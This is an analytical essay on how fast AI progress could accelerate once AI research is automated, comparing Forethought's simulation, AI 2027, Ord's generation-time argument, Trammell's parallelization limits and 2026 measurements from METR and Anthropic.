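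Forethought says that AI progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times its recent pace without a major change of paradigm. The model's assumptions guarantee this, because 30 years of progress would take 30 orders of magnitude of effective compute and no run has more than 16 available. The result doesn't depend on the exact limit, since raising the top of the range by 6 orders of magnitude, as Davidson did in response to criticism, would still leave it far short of 30. But it gives little reason for confidence to readers who doubt the limits. Forethought thinks a new paradigm is a more plausible route to such a year than far more distant limits.

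### Easy gains taken before full automation

The main simulation goes directly from human researchers to ASARA, but by the time ASARA arrives, weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy gains. In Forethought's example, ASARA speeds up software progress 30-fold, when its predecessors may have already sped it up tenfold.

Forethought's main model allows for software progress before ASARA by lowering r and the distance to the limits. Forethought also built a "gradual boost" variant that simulates this earlier progress directly. AI at first makes software progress 10% faster, and the boost rises linearly over five years to a maximum factor of between 2 and 32. Since the variant doesn't need the main model's allowances, Forethought removes them. This raises the median r from 1.2 to 1.7, with a range of 0.57 to 5.1, and increases the distance to the limits by three years, to between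 9 and 19 years.

| Amount of AI progress | Within | Main model | Gradual boost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 56% | 59% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 48% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 17% | 32% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 24% |

(The main model's figures come from a repeat run, which is presumably why two of them are a percentage point lower than before.)

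The gradual variant produces a more dramatic explosion than the main model, which is odd because it takes away the easy gains. Forethought attributes this to the variant's more aggressive inputs, and the size of the changes supports that explanation. The share of runs that start with r above 1 rises from 58% to 74%, and the share with limits more than ten years away rises from 60% to 90%. Davidson has said that the gradual variant would give a slower takeoff than the main model if both used the same inputs.

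The variant's 32% also measures something slightly different, because it can include a dramatic year that comes before full automation. A boost that climbs from 1.1 to 8 over five years averages about 4.5, which would produce nearly 23 years' worth of software progress, or more than 11 years of AI progress, before the boost reached its maximum. The median distance to the limits is 14 years. This rough calculation leaves out the feedback loop and the growing difficulty of research, but it suggests that a large part of the explosion could come before full automation.

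For someone planning safety work, that is better news than the probabilities suggest, because people would still be contributing to the research during some of the fastest progress and would see it coming. But the systems at the start of the window would be much more capable than those in the main model, so there could be less time between full automation and AI that people can't control, even if the remaining progress were slower.

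### From probabilities to months

Forethought reports how much progress fits into a fixed period. The doubling rule also gives the time that a fixed amount of progress takes. The next table compares how much r and the initial speed-up affect the time from deployment to three years of AI progress, first with a constant r and then with r falling to zero at limits 11 years away. In every case p is 0.3.

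| Initial speed-up | r at the start | Months if r stays constant | Months if r falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 68 | 147 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

At a speed-up of 8, lowering r from 2.4 to 0.6 lengthens the window from about three months to more than five years. This is the usual reason for treating r as the crucial number.

The window can be short even when r is below 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. In the last row, r is 0.95 and progress slows from the first doubling onwards, yet three years of progress arrive about as quickly as they do with a speed-up of 8 and an r of 2.4. This is because the initial jump is large enough to keep the pace high for the 24 doublings of software that make up those three years of progress. Even if r falls, the pace only drops from 32 times the old rate to about 11 times by the last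 doubling.

Evidence that r is below 1 is therefore not very reassuring without evidence that the first speed-up will be modest. The reverse also holds to some extent, because a high r can make up for a small first speed-up, as it did in the example with a speed-up of 2, though this takes about a year.

The slow and fast cases below use roughly the lower and upper quartiles of the speed-up and r. Only about one run in sixteen has both inputs at or below their slow values, and about one in sixteen has both at or above their fast values. In both cases, the limits stay 11 years away, p is 0.3 and r falls steadily.

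| Case | Initial speed-up | r at the start | 1 year of progress | 3 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 4 | 0.7 | 9 months | 107 months | Practically never | Practically never |
| Median | 8 | 1.2 | 2.7 months | 7.3 months | 26 months | Practically never |
| Fast | 16 | 2.1 | 1.1 months | 1.8 months | 2.1 months | 11 months |

The three cases are fairly close together for the first year of progress and then diverge widely. The window lasts between one and nine months in all three cases if it ends after one year of progress, but it could last two months or go on indefinitely if it ends after six years of progress.

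Some of the entries are artefacts of the model. In the fast case, nine years of progress take only 2.6 months, and the tenth takes almost nine months more because software has nearly run into its ceiling. At the peak, software doubles about every six hours. Companies now spend months training a leading model, so this could only happen if training became faster by a similar factor. (Forethought's variant that charges for retraining gives almost the same probabilities as the main model.)

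The slow case is also unrealistic, because it assumes the company buys no new chips. After about 20 months, software is improving more slowly than it did before ASARA, despite the extra labour, because ideas have become much harder to find and compute hasn't grown. If growing compute still added half a year of AI progress to each calendar year, three years of progress would take about 27 months instead of 107, even ignoring how much the extra chips would help software research. In the median case, the same correction saves less than a month on the first three years of progress, but it shortens the wait for six years of progress from 26 months to about 17.

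Davidson's speed-up calculator handles growing compute more carefully, for worlds in which r is below 1. It is the closest thing to an update of Forethought's estimate, and the probabilities from August 2025 appear to be the latest that Forethought has published. Davidson's quick guess is that even without a software intelligence explosion, AI would progress at 2.1 times its recent pace. At that rate, one year's worth of progress would take about six months, three years' worth 17 months, six years' worth 34 months and ten years' worth 57 months.

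### What the extra years of progress might bring

In the median case, AI that already matches human researchers would take seven months to improve as much as AI did between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Forethought expects the resulting systems to be significantly superhuman in many broad domains.

Greenblatt tries to describe more exactly what a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress, would mean. His description includes more and faster copies of the AI, as well as a gain in ability equivalent to moving up 100-million-fold in the ranking of a profession. To make that gain easier to picture, Forethought assumes that the median technical employee at a frontier AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so going from this person to the very best is a thousandfold rise in rank, or 3 orders of magnitude. A 100-million-fold rise is 8 orders of magnitude, or about 2.7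 steps of that size, which Forethought rounds to three.

The ranking can't be taken literally beyond the first step, since nobody ranks higher than first. It rests on the assumption that ability grows at the same rate past the human range as within it. The example starts from AI as good as the top experts, while ASARA only matches the average researcher at the company. If the six years began at ASARA, Forethought's 30 million superintelligent researchers would be slightly less capable.

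The model may overstate the effect of gains in ability. Davidson calculated that its median inputs imply research becomes about four times as fast for every tenfold increase in effective compute. He then combined AI 2027's survey on the value of top researchers with Greenblatt's estimate of the compute needed to get from a weaker expert to a better one, and got a factor of only 2.2. He called this a fairly big discrepancy, but the comparison is rough because Greenblatt assumes that developers would spend some of the extra compute on running more and faster copies instead of smarter ones. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, r is lower too, and the times in the later columns of the table above are too short.

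### Tenfold in 17 months, with no initial jump

All these windows begin with a jump in the speed of software progress, and most of the evidence for its size comes from surveys and guesswork. Chan and colleagues instead assume that software improves exactly as fast on the first day after full automation as it does today, and calculate how long the feedback loop alone would take to make progress ten times as fast.

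They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across three fields of AI, which gives 1.40 for λ, the exponent on research labour, and 1.01 for β. The ratio of the two is an r of about 1.39, and the gap between them is 0.39. Each doubling therefore raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.39, about 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold rise in pace takes

log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings

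which they round up to nine. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, the recent doubling time of training efficiency. The nine doublings then take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months, or, as a single formula,

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This looks gentler at first than Forethought's median case, in which the pace is eight times as high from the beginning. But Forethought's pace peaks at about 11 times and then declines, while Chan and colleagues' is still accelerating steeply when the calculation stops. If they continued the calculation forever, all the remaining doublings would take less than two months in total. They don't suggest that this would happen, since their calculation has no ceiling and they say that r must eventually fall below 1.

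Nine doublings of training efficiency are a 512-fold gain, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. Measured by effective compute, that is nearly three years of AI progress in 17 months. Forethought's median window for three years of progress is less than half as long, even though it is based on a lower r. Most of the difference comes from the initial jump in speed, which Chan and colleagues' calculation leaves out. Adding an eightfold speed-up to it would shorten the 17 months to about two.

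The 17 months depend on λ as well as r. Ho and Whitfill themselves regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, as in Forethought's model, the gap between λ and β shrinks from 0.39 to 0.17. A tenfold rise in pace then takes 20 doublings, and the 17 months become 37. That estimate still ignores any shortage of compute or data, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates considered here.

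I take the calculation mainly as evidence that a dramatic acceleration doesn't require a large first jump. The date it gives for the acceleration is much less reliable.

### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of this period, uses a different method. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed milestones, estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next without AI, and shortened those times according to how much AI would speed up the research. Their estimates rely less on r and more on judgements about how hard each step would be.

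Forethought roughly converted between the two forecasts. In *AI 2027*'s median forecast, it takes eight months to get from a superhuman coder, which Forethought treats as roughly equivalent to ASARA, to a "superintelligent AI researcher". This system exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at an AI company. Forethought counts each such gap as a thousandfold rise in rank, and the step from ASARA to the best human as a hundredfold rise. Multiplied together, these are again a 100-million-fold rise, or six years of AI progress on Greenblatt's estimate. *AI 2027* therefore fits six years of progress into eight months, compared with 26 months in Forethought's median case.

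The scenario then takes five more months to reach superintelligence in every field. If those months contain another four years of progress, *AI 2027* fits ten years into 13 months, and only about 20% of Forethought's runs are faster. Every step of this conversion is a guess, especially the last four years, but it places *AI 2027* towards the fast end of Forethought's range without making it an outlier.

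The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since become more cautious about the feedback loop. Its December 2025 model centres on research taste, which the group considers a more natural unit than Davidson and Houlden's parallel copies. The model tests whether improvements in taste alone, with no extra chips or better coding, would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. In the old model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, it takes 1.2 times as long, so taste alone would not sustain an acceleration. Taste alone does sustain one in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as the old model.

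This 38% is well below Forethought's probability of about 60% that progress accelerates, but the new model also includes growing compute and continuing gains from automated coding, both of which can keep a takeoff going when taste can't. By coincidence, the model also gives a 38% probability of getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as quickly as the old model's median. That is almost twice Forethought's rough 20%, though it comes from a group that is less confident in the feedback loop. Including compute also makes very slow takeoffs less likely.

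The model's other results start from an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff but may still need people to choose the experiments. They end with AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, by twice the gap between the best and the median professional.

| From automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall view |
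| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Eli Lifland adjusts the model's results towards faster takeoffs, especially for the three-year figure. The model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which might not help within months but could make a large difference within three years. Lifland also expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute. Lifland thinks unknown mistakes in the model probably make its takeoffs too fast rather than too slow, but that the other considerations outweigh this.

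These figures start before research taste is automated, so the time from *full* automation to superintelligence should be shorter. How much shorter depends on how long people keep directing automated coders before research taste is automated too. If that stage lasted a year, some of the two-year runs would leave only one year after full automation.

In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training runs that turn better methods into better models. This made takeoff somewhat slower and reduced the chance of very fast takeoffs. One of its three forecasters also adds a minimum of six months to a quarter of the simulated takeoffs, to allow for delays that an idealised model could miss, and caps many of the longest ones to reflect automated chip production. New evidence on research taste pushed the forecasts toward faster takeoff, and Lifland raised the estimate of how quickly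 AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 in the model's units. All of the group's forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as technically possible and that no government slows them down. Forethought also assumes that nobody pauses.

Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the group's model less for the speed of takeoff than for when automated coding will arrive. In December 2025 he wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the inputs. The comparisons above support this view. Forethought's median case, Davidson's calculator and Chan and colleagues' calculation all start from similar equations, but three years of progress take seven months in the first and about 17 months in the other two. The three differ mostly in whether they include a first jump, a ceiling and growing compute.

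## Training time, serial work and other limits on the pace

In Forethought's model, each improvement in AI software adds to the research workforce as soon as someone finds it. Real AI systems improve in steps, because a company has to train a new model before that model can do any research. Many experiments also can't begin until earlier ones have finished. The smooth equations leave out these delays, so they could give the wrong number of months even with the right value of r.

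### Shorter training runs

Training a leading model takes about three months. If each new generation of AI researchers took that long to train, only two would fit in a seven-month window. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a company could shorten its training runs as research sped up.

If a new method halves the computation that training requires, the same chips can train an equally capable model in half the time. Suppose that, ignoring training time, software must double five times for the pace of research to double. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling. Each doubling then raises the pace by 12% instead of 15%, so progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In general, including training time raises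 the number of doublings needed from N to N + 1.

Accounting for retraining matters most for forecasts of the fastest acceleration. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace of progress, two doublings are needed with retraining.

When Forethought added this rule to its simulation in August 2025, the results changed little. Three years of AI progress fit into one year in 57% of simulation runs with retraining and 56% without, and into four months in 41% either way. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 19%, probably because the rule also works in reverse. When progress slows, training runs can grow longer again, which frees efficiency gains for better AI models. In the main model, progress slows very abruptly as software nears its limits, and the rule makes that slowdown more gradual.

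The correction is also small because it applies only to changes in pace after ASARA arrives. In the median case, software would have to double 20 times for the pace to double, so one extra doubling makes little difference. (The correction should arguably be two doublings, since Forethought counts a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, but 22 is also close to 20.) Forethought assumes that its estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time. If training runs had to shrink in proportion to an eightfold speed-up, they would drop from three months to about 11 days on the day ASARA was deployed. The simulation doesn't model how a company would achieve that reduction.

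A second calculation in Forethought's retraining note shows how much training time matters. It assumes that a company has just spent 100 days training an AI that can do all its research, and that software is improving about ten times as fast as today. The company then uses half of its training compute to find better algorithms and half to train the AI further. The table compares this company with one that can apply every new algorithm immediately, and with one whose first training run took only 30 days. It lists the number of months until software becomes infinitely good, which can happen because the calculation sets no limit on how good software can get.

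| Software doublings needed to double the pace | New algorithms apply at once | 30-day first training run | 100-day first training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With 100-day runs, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, compared with 20% longer under the N + 1 rule. The results differ because under the rule companies have already been shortening their runs as AI gradually took over more of the research, whereas in the table full automation arrives suddenly, while companies still train models for months. A sudden jump at ASARA therefore implies a longer delay from retraining. Forethought's main simulation combines a sudden jump with the smaller N + 1 correction, which somewhat favors a fast explosion.

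Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to run its full course within ten months unless training runs have become much shorter by then, or companies can gain a lot by improving finished models. The N + 1 rule also holds only if developers can spread a shorter run efficiently over the same chips. If too much of the training has to happen in sequence, the delay could be much longer than the rule implies.

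### Loops with a minimum length

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord centres his analysis on the length of the loop, which he calls the *generation time*. This is the time it takes to get from an AI system to the improved system it helped build.

Suppose each turn takes three months and increases an AI system's ability by the square of its current level. A system that starts at 1 then improves as follows.

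| Months | Ability | Growth over the last turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | |
| 3 | 2 | 2 times |
| 6 | 6 | 3 times |
| 9 | 42 | 7 times |
| 12 | 1,806 | 43 times |
| 15 | 3,263,442 | 1,807 times |

Each turn multiplies ability by a larger factor than the last, so growth is faster than any exponential. But ability stays finite at every date, because only four turns fit into a year and each adds a finite amount. If improvements fed back continuously under the same rule, ability would reach infinity after three months, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

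Ord proves that growth of this kind reaches infinity in a finite time only if it meets two conditions:

- The turns must shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would all be over within two years. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year would not, because their sum grows without limit. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
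- Ability must eventually pass every level, however high. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

Both conditions must be met. A small, constant improvement per turn is enough if the turns shorten fast enough, but no amount of improvement per turn can make up for turns that don't.

As Ord says, hardly anyone in this debate expects infinite ability, and Forethought's simulation has a ceiling that rules it out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes an intelligence explosion, which it defines as reaching infinity in finite time, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. A minimum loop time would prevent an intelligence explosion in this sense but not self-sustaining acceleration. For example, the system in the table accelerates enormously even though its loop never gets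 shorter.

Ord's more useful point about the length of the window is that doubling times don't show how long each generation takes. In the table, the doubling time for ability falls from three months to about eight days by the last generation, yet each generation still takes three months. Forethought's model includes only doubling times, so it can't show whether anyone could train new models quickly enough to achieve them.

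Ord thinks generation times probably can't shrink below some minimum. Some improvement loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Redesigning the main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but this would probably soon stop helping if the underlying model stayed the same.

If the loop's length has a floor and each turn improves AI by a constant factor, Ord expects AI to improve exponentially at first, at the pace of human research. Growth would speed up as AI takes over the work and the loop gets shorter. Once the loop reaches the floor, growth would settle into a much faster but steady exponential, then eventually level off as AI approaches some limit. Forethought's median case accelerates only a little, so a floor matters more for the runs in which progress accelerates sharply.

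A rough calculation shows how much a floor could lengthen the window. It uses Forethought's equations and the inputs of its median and fast cases, but assumes the research workforce improves only when a new model arrives, at fixed intervals. Each new model includes every improvement found by then.

| Time for three years of AI progress | No delay | New model every month | New model every three months |
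| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median case | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| Fast case | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months |

A three-month loop nearly doubles the median window and triples the fast one. In the fast case, six years of progress would take about nine months instead of two. The delay could be shorter, because upgrades to finished models can reach the AI researchers within days and the initial speed-up may already account for some training time. It could also be longer, because a model can't fully benefit from ideas found after its training begins. Either way, a floor of a few months makes windows of a few weeks very unlikely but still allows three years of progress in about a year.

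It would be hard to tell from early measurements which kind of growth was under way. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard equations would suggest it was heading for infinity. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, growth would get faster every month but never reach infinity. He suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.

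Ord doesn't conclude that a minimum time for each cycle of AI improvement would make the process safe. If automation made AI progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, what would have been three years of progress at the earlier pace would still take less than four months.

### Dividing research among millions of workers

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same things twice. But in research, a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if people can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

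Forethought's equation allows for some of this, but it assumes that every doubling of the workforce raises the pace by the same 23%, however many researchers there already are. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

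He therefore adds another input, *parallelization technology*, which is whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would count, because engineers could test many changes on it simultaneously. So would Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents. At any time, whichever is scarcer, research labour or parallelization technology, determines how fast research can go.

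AI research has at least two bottlenecks of this kind. One is what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments, meaning that some computations have to wait for the results of others. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten the longest chain of steps within each one. The other is coordination, because a million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and agree on which directions to pursue.

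What happens after automation depends on how quickly the means of dividing research improve.

| Improvement in the means of dividing research | Result in Trammell's model |
| --- | --- |
| At least as fast as research labour grows | An explosion, as in the standard models |
| Slower than research labour, but faster than the technology being researched | An explosion, but a slower one |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no indefinite acceleration |

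Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to divide up their work. If so, estimates of r come from a period when limits on dividing up work rarely mattered, and they can't show which case would apply if research labour jumped 900-fold and then doubled every week or two. In his model, r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but r above 1 no longer guarantees one. By his reasoning, Forethought's roughly 60% probability that progress accelerates should be somewhat lower, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

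The delay depends on how much labour AI research can absorb. In Forethought's median case, research labour grows about 17 million-fold during the first three years' worth of progress. If labour beyond 1,000 times the initial ASARA workforce added nothing, that progress would take about 29 months instead of seven. If the limit were a million times the initial workforce, it would take about eight months. These figures probably overstate the delay, because Forethought counts gains in ability as extra workers, and a smarter researcher needs less coordination than a thousand new colleagues.

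Trammell gives several reasons why automated research might still go very fast:

- AI systems could get smarter, including at choosing experiments, much more quickly than people can.
- New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. The switch from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together.
- AI researchers presumably won't leave a company to start a competitor.
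- Developers could eventually make a team of AI systems more varied in its thinking than a human team. Today's copies are far too similar, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He mainly disagrees with forecasts of when it would happen. He also says almost nobody has studied how easily research can be divided.

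Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the effect of crowding, which can now only be guessed at. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train. The results would show how large a group can get before its agents begin to repeat each other's work or spend too much effort on coordination, and how far better coordination tools could raise that limit. The time is held equal because ideas also get harder to find as a project advances, and the experiment has to separate that effect from crowding. A small model would not reveal much about serial depth at the frontier, where a single experiment can take weeks.

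### Learning methods that no human has written about

Even a well-coordinated workforce needs training data. In September 2026, Forethought identified two reasons why data could slow each turn of the loop. The first is that AI systems learn today's research methods from a vast amount of human writing and code. When AI researchers invent a replacement for the transformer, there will be no tutorials or discussions to learn from, and current systems learn poorly from a handful of papers. So an AI system that matches human researchers on familiar methods might fall behind them on methods it invents. Forethought calls the resources needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

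The second reason is data quality. Developers now improve their data partly by filtering out bad examples and paying experts to write good ones. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes time and scarce compute. Forethought thinks AI can do this because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating. If every step took 50% longer, each could still be shorter than the one before. In the median case, this would lengthen the window from about seven months to 11. But the argument requires the slowdown to stay about the same size. If better examples took more and more compute to produce while the supply of chips stayed fixed, the slowdown would grow with every step and could cancel out the acceleration. There is some evidence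 against a large effect, because developers in many areas already use data close to the best human experts can provide, and software progress may not have slowed there.

Forethought takes more seriously the possibility that software progress depends on ever larger training runs, which could halve r and prevent an explosion. But its estimate of 1.2 for r already includes a reduction of almost that size to account for the fixed amount of hardware, so halving the estimate would count the same problem twice.

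### Tasks that AI can't yet do

By definition, ASARA can do every task in AI research, so a task that is hard to automate should delay the start of the window instead of lengthening it. But a company might announce that it had automated research while people still did a few of the tasks, and those tasks could slow everything else. If AI did 90% of the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times as fast.

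*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the example above, if the human share of the work fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. The limit keeps rising as long as automation keeps reducing the share of work that people do. Whether it would rise fast enough is an empirical question that the theory doesn't settle. The last few tasks could be the hardest to automate, and a company might also want to keep some of them for people, such as deciding whether a new model is safe to deploy.

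Two of the four economists, Davidson and Houlden, also built Forethought's simulation, but this model covers much more than software. It represents the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software helps engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. The model also includes a financial loop, in which a more productive economy can pay for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A software loop too weak to sustain explosive growth alone could therefore still contribute to an explosion.

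*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the research, estimates that AI taking over 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Hardware research matters especially because its returns have diminished much less than those of other fields. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

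These percentages are a poor guide to timing, because growth could take many decades to become extreme just above the threshold. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. Both the 13% threshold and the six-year figure assume that abundant AI labour can make up for slow progress on tasks that only people can do. This is the assumption most favourable to an explosion, but Davidson, Halperin and colleagues themselves think bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI.

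If retraining, coordination or tasks that still needed people stretched the time available from months to years, hardware growth would offset some of the delay, because the world's stock of AI computing power has recently doubled about every seven months.

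## What AI companies' data from 2026 say about the model's inputs

AI wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase at the start of 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Forethought published its simulation between those dates, when there was little direct evidence of how AI affects AI research. Companies and outside evaluators have since released measurements relevant to most of the model's inputs, although each needs some conversion before it can be used in the model.

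### How close AI research is to full automation

Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. They take the figures from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

OpenAI reports that its staff use AI in nearly every part of the company, and that agents help train, evaluate and secure future models. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

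Both companies are still far from ASARA. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, they would finish only 1.35 times as fast. The debugging tasks that GPT-6 fails take people hours or days, whereas a research project can take months.

People also still decide what to work on. Anthropic's models already beat skilled researchers at some well-specified experiments. In one test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about three times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

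The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a decision that turned out badly, and asked its models what to do next. A separate model judged that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because the test included only bad human decisions, it doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. In another experiment, Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers on an AI safety problem, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

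AI research is clearly becoming more automated, but the date of full automation is uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help.

### How much faster progress has become

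In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps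 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

These figures describe AI progress as a whole, while Forethought's initial speed-up refers only to software. If software and compute used to contribute equally and compute kept growing as before, an overall speed-up of 1.9 means software improved about 2.8 times as fast, and the lower figure of 1.4 means 1.8 times. Forethought's range for ASARA starts at 2, with a median of 8. If AI that still needs close supervision for most of the work has already sped up software progress by a factor of 2 or 3, the bottom of that range is hard to defend.

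The jump at full automation need not be larger, because current AI may already have produced part of the speed-up. If ASARA makes software improve eight times as fast as in 2020–2024 and current AI has already achieved a 2.8-fold speed-up, ASARA would add a further factor of about 3. That factor may be smaller, because progress had already picked up before METR's comparison began. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The 2026 evidence therefore favours a large total speed-up that arrives partly before full automation, as in Forethought's gradual variant.

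METR's result also allows a rough check of how much extra research labour helps. The forecaster Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from it:

1. Doubling overall progress requires software to improve 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
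3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so by now the gain needs to be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain. In Forethought's equation, a 12-fold gain in labour makes software improve 2.1 times as fast if it works like adding researchers, and 3.5 times as fast if it works like making them think faster. The speed-up of 2.8 lies between the two, so the equation is roughly consistent with the first data from inside a company to test it.

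This isn't a strict test, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026), reviewing one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, gave the company's staff survey little weight because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Still, the new figures help with a dispute from April 2026, when Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4 times. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the requirement at only about 5 times, if the gain meant that people worked as if time had slowed down around them. If progress really has doubled with a reported gain of 12, Anthropic's estimate was much too high.

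### The current pace of software progress

Forethought assumed that training efficiency, including improvements made after the main training run, had been doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects newer estimates, which range from about 3 to 10 times a year. The last column below shows how long three years of AI progress would take in Forethought's median case at each pace, with everything else unchanged.

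| Estimate of recent progress | Gain per year | Time to double | Median window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main training run only | 3 times | 7.6 months | 9 months |
| All software, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 8 months |
| Forethought's baseline | 4 times | 6 months | 7 months |
| All software, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 3.6 months | 4 months |

The first row leaves out fine-tuning and other later improvements, so it probably understates the total. The last row is Epoch AI's very uncertain guess. Since AI may already have contributed to that pace, the four-month figure is best read as a lower bound.

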